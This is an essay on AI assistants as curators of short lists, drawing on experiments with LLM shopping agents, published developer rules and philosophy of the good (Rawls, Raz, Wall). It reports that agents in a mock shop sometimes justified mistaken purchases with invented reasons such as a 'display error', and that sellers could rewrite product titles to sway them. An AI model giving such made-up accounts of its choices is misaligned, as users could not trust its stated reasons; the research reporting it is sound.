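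A language model may not work in separate stages as a ranking pipeline does, but its short list still reflects answers to the same questions. A user who says "I've just moved here" may simply be explaining why they don't know the city, or may be hinting that they are lonely. An assistant that recommends a choir as a way to make friends has assumed the user is lonely, but someone who has just left a crowded family house might want a quiet evening in a library.

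An assistant also needs criteria to make the list, and most people state only a few. As he recounts in *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked what breed to get. It named eight breeds. Four of the descriptions mentioned families or children, although Sunstein hadn't, and none mentioned how long the breed lives or what it costs to feed. Sunstein, who knows a lot about dogs, called the answer excellent, though it addressed more than he had asked about.

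Developers guide their models on how to fill such gaps. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, an assistant should generally assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Unless there is evidence otherwise, it should also assume that they have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity. The first assumption is mostly a guess about what people want, while the second looks more like a modest view of the good life. If the Portuguese class and a casino night seemed equally suitable, an assistant following the second assumption would favour the class. OpenAI describes these assumptions as subtle defaults that must never override instructions, but the newcomer has given hardly any.

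A more capable model would still have to make value judgments when choosing what to list. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls defaults a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. It also accepts that deciding what counts as helpful involves value judgments, and that intelligence alone can't settle the trade-offs.

Choosing for the average person can serve many people badly. If 60 of every 100 newcomers would most enjoy the quiz and 40 a quiet evening, an assistant that chooses for the average newcomer sends all 100 to the quiz. A list of three can include both options, which is a good reason to offer a list.

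The assistant may then search the web, and its search terms affect which options it finds. "Social activities for newcomers" will bring up the choir and the quiz, while "quiet places open late" will bring up the library. If the search returns fifteen activities, the assistant has to drop twelve to offer three.

When an assistant names a favourite, it moves from judging that any of the listed options might suit the user to judging that one would suit them best. An assistant that can pay may skip the list. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) report that in November 2026 the company was gradually giving some adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States a payment wallet that its agents can use to buy things.

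### What three agents bought

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to study how such agents choose. The shop had eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, with eight real Amazon products in each, shown in two rows of four. The agent saw the page and bought one product. The researchers told it that the shopper had no particular requirements, and asked it to judge what would work well for "a typical person".

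The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the extended reasoning that some models can do before answering. These are older models. By July 2026, OpenAI was already introducing GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The results therefore show what kinds of behaviour to look for in today's assistants, but they don't establish how those assistants shop.

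The researchers first ran each category 1,000 times with the products in random positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two agents bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands, including Amazon Basics and Arrow, never sold. The agents had the same products and vague instructions, but they behaved as if they had different ideas of what a typical person wants.

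Allouah and colleagues then randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and estimated how much each affected the agents' choices. In effect, they reconstructed a value model from the outside. Leaving out the column, a scarcity label, the appeal of the particular product and chance, the formula for Claude Sonnet 4 was roughly

Score = 1.22 × top row + 1.06 × "Overall Pick" badge − 0.14 × "Sponsored" tag − 1.62 × ln(price) + 4.91 × rating + 0.42 × ln(number of reviews)

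Each of the first three features equals 1 if the product has it and 0 if it doesn't, and ln is the natural logarithm. An agent's chance of buying a product is e^score for that product divided by the sum of e^score for all eight products.

The table gives the price change that would cancel out each feature's effect, calculated from the feature's weight divided by the weight on price. For the top row, 1.22 ÷ 1.62 is about 0.75, and e^0.75 is about 2.1, so a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could charge a little over twice as much and be no less likely to make the sale.

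| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

All three agents favoured the top row, but in different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selling about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to disregard position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and partly reduced the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

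The agents also made mistakes that no set of values would justify. When eight products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9.3% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. The agents had to explain their choices, and some of their explanations for these mistakes were odd, such as that the lower price was a display error or that they had chosen the standard price.

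While the researchers were working, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so they could compare the two. The bestselling brands of desk lamp and toilet paper changed. The Fitbit Versa's share of watch sales fell by 25.1 percentage points, and selections went from leaning slightly towards the bottom row to leaning clearly towards the top. Neither the products nor any shopper's tastes had changed. When X changed its weight on replies between friends, a named executive explained why. The Gemini sales changed because of a routine update, and there may have been no decision about particular products to explain.

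Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only its real features and the sales figures. In three quarters of the tests this made no significant difference, but in the rest the gains were large. A new title for one mouse pad put "Large" and "Non-Slip Waterproof" nearer the front, and the mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, rewriting added 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the agent.

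### People and agents facing the same choice

These experiments had no human shoppers for comparison. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 17 models and 30 people to choose between the same pairs of similar products. In some trials one product carried an extra sentence, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for four of the models.

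| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

The human figures are imprecise because only 30 people took part, and only the effect of the extra sentence was statistically significant. Even so, most of the models relied on ratings far more than people did. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, hardly compared the products and nearly always chose the first one it was shown.

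The models seemed to consider factors in order. When the two ratings were equal, the models chose mainly on price, and being cheaper added 75.5 points for GPT-5 and 93.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the researchers also made prices equal, the extra sentence added 53.3 points for GPT-5. The size of a difference mattered little. A small price advantage often decided the choice, and a much larger one had little further effect.

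Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user. "The user is on a tight budget" made price dominate and largely suppressed the effect of everything else. Telling the models that the user didn't trust experts almost eliminated the effect of an expert's endorsement. The researchers compare these statements to switches. That is encouraging if the user has a single overriding concern, but people who mention that money is tight usually want price to count for more without overriding everything else. If the newcomer's assistant worked the same way, a passing remark about rent could lead it to list the three cheapest evenings out in the city, regardless of the newcomer's other preferences.

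### A judgment or a quirk?

Ratings and column position both affected what the agents bought, but only ratings bear on whether a watch is worth buying. A shopper might accept better reviews as a reason for a choice, even if they would have weighed the reviews differently, but nobody would accept "it was in the third column". The reconstructed formula can't distinguish the two because it records only as-if judgments. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved as if being in the top row were worth paying double for, even though nobody believes that it is.

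Shops often put their best matches at the top, so an agent that favours the top row may be treating position as evidence of quality. This explanation is harder to apply to columns, because the three agents favoured different ones.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, separate information from presentation more carefully. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the extra sentence, whether the sentence was a bestseller claim or a neutral remark, so those choices alone couldn't show which had more influence. The premium that brought its choices to an even split was about 2% for the neutral remark and about 13% for the bestseller claim, or $17 on a $130 item.

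Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which was an old model when the audit appeared in October 2026. The audit also covered GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Haiku models, Amazon's Nova Micro, two Llama 3 models and Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

| Sentence added to the product | Extra price GPT-4o would accept |
|---|---|
| "Recommended by audio experts" (headphones) | 19.8% |
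| "Recommended by audio experts" (coffee machine) | 1.9% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% |

Buecheler and colleagues point out that a large effect doesn't by itself show an irrational bias. An endorsement from audio experts is useful evidence about headphones but almost irrelevant to coffee machines, and GPT-4o responded accordingly. A sensible shopper might consider the endorsement, though whether it is worth a fifth of the price is debatable. In the last row, however, both sentences report the same fact, and GPT-4o would have had the user pay 22% more because of cheerful wording. Llama-3.3-70B and Jev showed no such effect, so it isn't inevitable in these systems.

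Whether a poor recommendation comes from a judgment or a quirk affects what a user can do about it. A user can often overrule a judgment by stating a preference. When Allouah and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore position and put price first, the effect of a 10% price cut on a product's odds of selling rose from about 20% to 81%, but some effect of position remained. A quirk like this position effect needs a technical remedy, such as shuffling the products, running the request several times and taking the most frequent choice.

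Removing the effect of position wouldn't make the assistant neutral. The market shares in the simulated shop came from 1,000 random layouts, so position effects had largely averaged out, yet one watch's share still differed by about 20 points between agents. Some of that gap may come from other quirks, such as favoring certain words in a product's title. But even a perfectly consistent agent would have to weigh battery life against price with no information about the person it was choosing for.

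The newcomer can't tell from a single reply whether the assistant chose the choir because singing helps people make friends or because the choir was the first search result. The stated reason would be equally true in both cases.

### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein uses the term "choice engines" for software that takes some information about a person and their preferences and returns one or more recommendations. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he argued that AI-powered engines could save people money and time and spare them ill health by making up for missing information and for biases that lead them to harm their future selves.

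Part of the argument is that measures aimed at everybody often fail to help the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on those who struggle to. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. An engine with enough information about each person could help those who would benefit and leave the rest alone.

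Sunstein's main example is buying a car. One model costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over the years. Many buyers choose the cheaper car because they give too much weight to the present. An engine could ask about a buyer's needs and tastes, then label three cars "Good", "Better" and "Best", or mark a single car "Best For You" and show the others on request. Sunstein acknowledges that engines can be more or less paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might show the prompt "are you sure you want to?", and a highly paternalistic one might forbid every option but its own.

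Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, connects the idea with John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that individuals know their own circumstances best. He thinks engines can correct mistakes while preserving that freedom, provided the law guards against manipulation and self-interested designers. In 2024, he also warned that AI might show new biases that people don't have, and a bias toward the third column looks like a good example.

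The car is a strong case because the engine compares dollars now with dollars later, and the buyer's tastes don't change. Choosing how to spend Thursday evenings is a harder case. Joining the choir means an awkward first night among strangers, and perhaps good friends in ten weeks. If the newcomer would rather stay on the sofa, an engine could treat that as bias towards the present or as a preference for being at home. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much this person values company, and the wish to stay in is consistent with both.

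Freedom of choice also protects shoppers less than it seems to, because someone who sees only the cars labeled "Best For You" needs a reason to ask for the others.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects that the engine determines what counts as a bias or a preference. Sunstein can answer that people would judge the results for themselves, as his usual standard requires. The essay responds that their judgment would change, because someone who accepts the engine's advice for years will come to want what it recommends.

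The essay also offers a different reading of Mill, who thought that people develop judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Accepting one recommendation for a car does no harm, but someone who accepts recommendations for every important decision for a decade will lose the ability to tell whether the advice is any good. They can still opt out, but they no longer know when they should, and a dishonest engine could exploit the habits that an honest one formed.

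As evidence, the essay cites a study in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on later exams taken without it. The result is worrying for schools, where the point of practice is to learn. It is less relevant to shopping, since hardly anyone buying a stapler wants to get better at judging staplers, and the time saved could go into choices that matter more. It may well apply to the newcomer, who is working out what kind of life to have in a new city. A short list with honest trade-offs would give them much more to think about than "Best For You" would.

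The objection also rests on a view of the good life, in which exercising judgment has value even when a machine would have chosen better. Sunstein could accept this and include it among the benefits an engine weighs. The engine would then have to determine which choices are worth leaving to the user.

### What developers promise

Under OpenAI's rules, the user makes the final decision. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's decision. An unofficial *Glossary* of terms from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access Claude models, defines autonomy as respecting people's right to make their own informed decisions about matters within their purview. How to spend a free Thursday is surely such a matter. But these principles apply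 most directly once the newcomer has options to choose from, and they don't determine which three activities the assistant names.

OpenAI is more specific about money. Its models must not pursue revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In one of its examples, a user on the free plan says money is tight and asks about upgrading, and the model should answer that the free plan may be enough. The models may still recommend a paid plan that clearly suits someone's needs. In 2026 OpenAI restated the commitment, saying it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

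OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements with American users on its free and $8-a-month plans. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the company promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and avoid placing them near sensitive topics such as mental health. Under this policy, the boxing gym could buy an ad beside the assistant's list but could not pay to be included in the list.

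The rule about revenue does not exclude other companies' interests. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give the models instructions. In OpenAI's example, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors' products, and the model should comply. A ticketing company could presumably have its assistant suggest only ticketed events. OpenAI allows this because it trusts that overly restrictive businesses will lose customers in an open market, but customers can leave for that reason only if they notice what is missing.

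A ban on sponsored answers cannot keep out every commercial influence either. In the simulated shop, a visible "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to buy a product, cutting its chance of selling from 10% to about 8% or 9%. But platforms decide which products get their badges, and the "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance from 10% to between 20% and 43%.

OpenAI's most useful rule for a short list is that an assistant acting for a user should agree with them on what it may do and spend before it books anything. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a plan and waits for approval. The plan includes a budget of $4,000 and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. OpenAI revised its rules in August 2026, and the changes it describes mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what its models can do.

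An assistant could do the same when it only makes suggestions. It might tell the newcomer, "I've assumed you want to meet people, that £15 is too much and that you'd like something every week." The newcomer could then correct any of these assumptions before reading about the choir. They still wouldn't know which activities the assistant had left out, but they would know enough to ask for a different list.

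## Is a thin theory of the good enough to curate by?

An assistant that tells the newcomer "I've assumed you want to meet people" has stated part of the standard it used to choose. There is a short argument that every curator who claims to help people must have such a standard:

1. A curator can't show everything.
2. So some rule decides what people see.
3. A curator who defends that rule as serving the user needs a standard of what serves the user.
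4. Any standard of what serves the user is a theory of the good.

If all four premises are true, a curator who claims to serve people relies on a theory of the good, even if they have never written one down. The argument doesn't establish how much that theory must contain, so a company that dislikes judging how people live could hope that very little is enough.

### Testing the premises

A curator can show every option. A village with six evening activities could fit them all on one screen, and the newcomer's app could let people scroll through all 200. But people stop looking before they reach the end of a long list, as the clicks on Expedia's hotel lists showed. A company could offer an empty search box instead of a list. That would suit someone who already wants a boxing gym, but not someone who would never think of typing "choir".

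The word "rule" also has to be read broadly. A friend who suggests a restaurant may follow no rule, an AI assistant has no written formula, and a lottery selects at random. If all of these count as rules, the premise is hard to deny but not very informative, because a process can decide what people see without anyone having a reason for the result.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about serving the user, which doesn't cover every curator. The publisher of a free directory can print the biggest advertisers first and say so. A company can draw lots to be fair to organisers. It might also appeal to its own rights. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that recommenders can obstruct the goals that free speech is meant to serve, such as true belief and democratic self-government, but adds that corporations might still have a protected right to use a particular design.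 If they have that right, the app's owners could defend their design to a regulator without mentioning the newcomer's good.

These cases limit the argument but don't refute it, because few companies are willing to stop claiming to help. A company that prints "Picked for you" above a list ordered by commission has claimed to serve the newcomer, so it owes them a justification of how the list does that. It wouldn't have this obligation if the heading were "Ordered by what organisers pay us".

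The last premise is true only if "theory of the good" includes accounts as modest as "people who ask the way want to get there". The designer of a map can help someone find the quickest way to the station without any view about good lives. The philosopher John Rawls's account of goodness explains why. A watch is good of its kind if it has what people reasonably want in a watch, such as keeping accurate time, and it is good for a particular person if it suits that person's aims. People need a view about how to live only when they ask whether the aims themselves are sensible. The map's designer never has to ask that, because the traveller supplies the aim of reaching the station. The newcomer has supplied hardly any aims, so the question is how modest the app's account can be.

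### What a thin theory contains

Rawls needed his thin theory for a thought experiment about justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, their religion or their plans. They can't favour their own way of life, because they don't know what it is, but they must want something or they would have no reason to prefer one principle to another. Rawls's answer was that they want *primary goods*, which rational people would rather have more of, whatever else they want. These include rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and self-respect, which he thought was perhaps the most important.

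Rawls says that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose with full information and careful thought. He accepts that this has some odd results. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and concludes that if this really is the man's nature and nothing can change it, counting grass is good for him.

Rawls was thinking about constitutions and the distribution of income, but his theory also suits a company that wants to help newcomers without ranking their ways of life. The company can drop a listing that charges £40 for a salsa class that doesn't exist, since losing £40 for nothing is bad on any plan of life. It can also insist on correct prices and times, although Rawls's list of primary goods leaves out information.

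Danger is a harder case. A serious injury gets in the way of almost any plan, so the company has good reason to remove a boxing class where careless teaching keeps putting beginners in hospital. But boxing hurts people even when the teaching is good, and whether the risk is worth taking depends on what boxing is worth to the person taking it. The company can't learn that from a thin theory, but it can publish the injury rate and let people decide.

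Rawls's principles of rational choice can even put some activities in order. Under one of them, people who don't yet know what they will want should keep their alternatives open, other things being equal. Suppose the Portuguese class accepts new students this week and not again until January, while the choir accepts new singers at any time. A newcomer who tries the class first can still try the choir next Thursday, so the app can put the class first this week without judging Portuguese to be better than singing.

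Under another principle, one plan is better than a rival if it achieves everything the rival would and something more. If two Portuguese classes have the same teacher and hours, but one costs £14 and the other £20, the app can drop the more expensive one.

None of this requires a company to say that one way of life is better than another. Political neutrality of justification means not basing political principles on the superiority of one view of the good life. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) allows that this kind of neutrality may be possible if people accept that it rests on specific values such as tolerance.

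### Why it can't fill five places

Suppose these tests remove 40 of the city's 200 activities. That cuts the number of possible sets of five from about 2.5 billion to about 820 million, but the company still has to pick one.

Rawls's principles probably wouldn't rule out the choir, the boxing gym, the quiz or the film club. The choir and the gym each offer something the other doesn't, so neither plan includes the other. Rawls expected that his principles would usually leave a group of plans they couldn't rank, and he thought a person's good was whichever of these they would choose after careful thought. The company can't make that choice for the newcomer, who wants the list so they can start thinking.

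If the company ranked the remaining options by how much each adds to people's primary goods, it would be adopting a substantive theory of the good. The Portuguese class might raise someone's income a little, and a networking evening for accountants might raise it more, so the networking evening would rank first. That ranking treats income as the purpose of an evening out, which is a bleak view of the good. Rawls used primary goods to compare what people have, and he deliberately didn't examine what they did with it.

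Self-respect is more promising. Rawls thought people's sense of their own worth depends partly on having a plan that uses their abilities in an interesting way, and partly on being appreciated by others whose company they enjoy. He also proposed that people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, which he called the Aristotelian Principle. Someone who can play both chess and draughts, for example, will generally prefer chess. A company could therefore favour evenings where people get better at something and others notice.

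That is more guidance than the name "thin" suggests, and it would rank most clubs above a night alone with random videos. But it can't rank the choir above the quiz. Rawls describes a tendency with exceptions, such as the man who counts blades of grass. Serious quiz teams train, as choirs do, and Rawls says the principle favours no particular kind of activity, since people can make almost any pastime more intricate.

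So a thin theory is enough to clean up a list, decide what each entry must disclose and settle some questions of timing, but not to choose the five. To choose them by lot, the company would have to ignore whatever it had learned about newcomers.

### Raz on the options a life needs

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that people need valuable things to choose from as well as the means to pursue them. His ideal is a person who is part author of their own life. Burra explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016) that this ideal requires, among other things, an adequate range of options.

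Raz used two invented people to show what makes options "adequate". The Man in the Pit has enough food and water to survive but can decide only trivial things, such as when to sleep. The Hounded Woman shares an island with a fierce animal and can think only about staying alive. Although both make choices all day, neither shapes the course of their life. Raz also required options varied enough for people, over a lifetime, to use the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and occupying their minds.

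Raz's theory would rule out a list of five pub quizzes. It also suggests a problem with a feed of 500 clips, if each choice affects only the next twenty seconds. A curator who followed Raz might include something physical, something imaginative and something mentally demanding, and would mix single evenings with activities that could last for years. Someone has to decide which differences between options matter before variety can be measured, and Raz's theory gives a reason to choose some differences over others.

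Raz was writing about the options a society provides, whereas the app directly changes only what people see. But a newcomer can't consider a club they have never heard of, and what the app shows can also affect which options exist. According to Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, Raz believed that people can pursue most values only where a social practice supports them. If the app never shows the cricket club, too few people may hear of it for the club to survive, and then cricket would no longer be available.

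### Wall on what makes a set of options good

In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall assumes that autonomy is one of the things that make a life go well, and asks which set of options is best for a person. Wall uses *robustness* to mean a combined score for the number and variety of options, and argues that a more robust set isn't always better.

People have an interest in being able to close off options, as they do when they marry. A choir might ask its members to come every Thursday until the Christmas concert, which leaves them fewer free evenings but may be what makes the choir worth joining. A company whose recommendations always favoured keeping choices open would therefore steer people away from commitments. Rawls's phrase "other things being equal" allows for this, but somebody has to know when other things are equal.

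The other reason is that some options are *enticing*, meaning that people who have them tend to take them. Wall's extreme case is the song of the sirens, which no sailor could resist. Less enticing options can still lead people to make choices they didn't want to make when they thought about them beforehand.

Suppose the app adds a sixth tile that plays short videos of the city's nightlife. The set now has more options and more variety. But the newcomer, who used to go out three Thursdays in four, now goes out only one in four and regrets spending the others on the sofa. By their own account they have less control over their evenings, so removing the tile would improve the set.

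Wall thinks curators can offer some enticing things, because people also need exposure to new ways of living, and some of these will entice them. Brown argues that recommenders can help people understand themselves, as the series Netflix kept suggesting did for Ellie House. A company could ask people about their plans in advance and hold them to their answers, but that might have kept those series from her. To distinguish enticements that trap people from those that help them discover something, a curator needs some view about which changes in a person are worth having.

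Wall divides the *quality* of a set of options into perceived quality, which is how well the options fit a person's own outlook, and objective quality, which is how much they are actually worth. Suppose one list offers a choir, a life-drawing class and an evening at an observatory, while another offers three seminars that promise to reveal how to get rich but teach nothing. The newcomer finds both lists equally appealing. On Wall's view, the newcomer could live autonomously with either list, because people can be autonomous while pursuing worthless things they believe in. The first list is still better for the newcomer. The app would record the same clicks on both, at least until people had tried the seminars and been disappointed.

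Objective quality isn't enough either, since a list of excellent activities does nothing for a person's autonomy if none of them appeals to that person. Wall also describes *vital options*, which a person must have to continue the life they have chosen. His example is a family farmer whose farm is no longer viable. A newcomer who has rung church bells for twenty years may need a bell tower far more than a balanced selection of activities. Wall therefore doubts that any general test, such as Raz's list of human drives, can show whether a set of options is adequate for a given person. He says an Old Order Amish community would pass Raz's test as stated, though he doesn't think such a community supports autonomy.

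A curator with a substantive theory therefore has to know as much about the user as one who simply follows preferences. Wall also sees a reason to add an option that would engage Henry, even if his range of options is already adequate. A society can keep adding options if it has the resources. An app with five slots can add something for Henry only by dropping something else, so it may have to settle for an adequate list.

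### Do bad options matter?

Raz believed that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good, so someone with no opportunity to do evil loses nothing important. David Enoch, in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), concludes that Raz went too far both in this claim and in holding that bad options don't matter to autonomy.

Raz imagined a man who wants to count pebbles on a beach because he wrongly believes it is worth doing. Raz says that counting them isn't in the man's interests, and Wall largely agrees. But Rawls thought that counting grass could be good for a man if it suited his nature. A company with a thin theory would have no objection to recommending a pebble-counting club that had keen members, whereas one that followed Raz could leave the club out as pointless.

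But according to Wall, turning down a worthless option may add to a person's autonomy. A newcomer who could have wasted the evening but deliberately went to the choir has done more to shape that evening than one who had only good options.

People also pursue good things in bad ways. Wall borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but painting is central to the life Gauguin has chosen, so Wall thinks he has a real interest in being able to go. Wall adds that this interest doesn't give Gauguin a claim, and nobody owes him the chance to treat his family badly. In a smaller case, a newcomer has promised to visit an elderly aunt every Thursday, when the city's only amateur orchestra rehearses. Breaking the promise may be wrong, but an app that hid the orchestra for the aunt's sake would keep something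 important from the newcomer.

Leaving a bad option off the short list is a smaller step for a curator than removing it from the whole catalogue. Wall points out that people always have opportunities to choose poorly, and that extra worthless options add nothing once someone has plenty of good ones. So the app doesn't have to give the casino one of its five places just so that the newcomer can refuse it. But Wall's reasons count against deleting the casino from the search results.

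### Who gets to say what is good?

Any substantive judgments that curators need may be wrong. Fifty friends advising fifty newcomers make different mistakes, but an app that advises everybody can send thousands of people to the wrong place because of one mistaken belief about loneliness. Those who hate it may stop opening the app, so the company never finds out. But a company that ranks by clicks or price can be just as wrong about what serves people. The risk of error is therefore a good reason to test a theory and make its recommendations easy to refuse, but not to do without one.

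Disagreement is a different problem, because it would remain even if everyone reasoned well. Thoughtful people differ about the worth of prayer, competition and solitude. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes nudges as paternalistic because they are guided by a substantive view of what people should choose. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when AI designed to support human flourishing may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and suggests individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination.

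It then considers accountability. Suppose the app's designers believe that being around other people is good for everyone, and the app keeps sending people to noisy rooms even though they find crowds painful. A company that had promised only to list events could say it never claimed to know what was good for them, but one that had promised to help them flourish would have to answer for the result.

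Still, people disagree less about what to include than about what to put first. Two people who disagree about whether music is better than sport will usually agree that both are worth an evening. They are more likely to disagree about including the casino or the strict religious group, but such cases are a small part of the 200.

I think the concentration of power is the most serious of the three objections. If most newcomers use one app, its owners can decide which clubs survive. They have that power under any ranking rule, but a substantive theory gives them a respectable reason to use it. A company that earns commission on tickets may sincerely come to believe that ticketed events are better for people, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it promotes them because of that belief or for the commission. Mistakes and disagreements are also much harder to resolve when only the company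 can change the list.

### Worth presenting without being best

A curator can judge that an activity is worth presenting without judging that it is the best one available. There may be no best one, so declining to name it isn't just a way to avoid the question.

In Floyd's account of Raz, two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Suppose a newcomer who knows all the facts can't call either the choir or the gym better. If the two were equally good, cutting the choir's price by £1 would make it better. If the newcomer still can't call it better, the two weren't equal. Raz thought many important choices are like this. Reason rules out some options and leaves several that a sensible person could take.

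*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a related idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who says that options can be "on a par". Such options are similar in value but very different in kind, and it may matter a great deal which one a person chooses.

More data won't reveal the best option if there isn't one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes this point about training AI systems on people's preferences, which is reliable only if people have a preference between any two options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system facing values that can't be ranked must weigh them against each other anyway, choose arbitrarily, or leave each decision to a person, which becomes impractical when there are many.

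A curator is better placed than most such systems, because the newcomer has to choose from the list anyway and leaving the last decision to them adds no work. The company could judge that 60 of the 200 activities are worth a newcomer's evening, show five a week in shuffled order, and get through all 60 in twelve weeks. Chance would decide only between activities that the company already has reason to recommend, so *The Specification Trap* seems too harsh for this case when it treats arbitrary tie-breaking as giving up the claim to be aligned with human values. The newcomer also gets a better answer than they would from a lottery over everything in the city, because the company can say that each of the five is worth trying and that it doesn't claim to know which is best.

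There is also a positive reason to leave the decision to the newcomer. Wall adopts Robert Nozick's idea that when no single ranking of goods is correct, people express their individuality in the mix they choose. An assistant that says it would start with the choir may be claiming to know a correct ranking that doesn't exist. It may also discourage the newcomer from making a choice that would have been partly their own creation.

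This answer has limits. Someone still has to set the threshold, and leaving the casino out of the 60 is a substantive judgment about gambling. Also, not every pair of options is incommensurable. For someone with a bad knee who likes music, the choir is better than boxing, and a company that ordered the two at random would be ignoring what that person had told it.

### More than one judge

Several curators could share the job. The city council, a church, a listings magazine and a students' union could each recommend five activities and say what they thought made an evening worthwhile. The newcomer could compare their recommendations, and no single theory would decide which clubs survived. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* proposes something similar, replacing centrally designed choice architecture with personal AI systems that would help people seek the truth for themselves.

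Competition among curators spreads power but doesn't necessarily reward good judgment. Curators who compete for attention have a reason to offer whatever is most enticing. If they all take their listings from the same ticketing sites, they will all miss the same activities. People may also choose badly between curators, as Schleef's experiment with two algorithms suggested. Someone also has to decide which curator a new user sees first.

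Another proposal is to write the rules with the people they affect. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues observe in *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) that designers may learn a lot about users from research but still decide how the system works and whether it has succeeded. A recommender built for the social good therefore reflects its designers' idea of that good. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and others to help design and evaluate such systems as full partners, not just as subjects of user studies, through democratic processes accountable to the people affected.

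On the newcomer's app, residents and organisers could decide together whether to admit the casino and whether each organiser should get one entry or several. That would partly settle who has the standing to judge. They would still have to judge, and a vote can go badly for small groups. If 100 residents vote on each of the five places and eight of them play cricket, cricket will probably never win a place.

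Floyd finds the same difficulty in Raz's own theory. Raz thought that everyone has a duty to help provide an adequate range of options for all, including minority religions, cultures and art forms. But he also thought that people may reasonably choose between incommensurable goods according to their own tastes and goals. So an opera lover who won't pay for a minority art form isn't irrational, and if most people are like that, the minority form won't get the support that Raz says it should. The residents could reserve one place in five for small groups, but the majority would have to agree.

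*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* adds that such decisions become political once several parties are involved, because the parties have different interests and unequal power. For example, a gym with paid staff can send someone to every meeting, but next year's newcomers, who will use the list, can't attend because they don't live in the city yet.

Public broadcasters openly select programmes based on cultural aims. The BBC and its counterparts abroad have long aimed to reach everyone, cover the full range of genres, serve minorities as well as majorities, and give people some experiences in common. The last aim can conflict with personalisation even when both approaches give a minority's music the same airtime.

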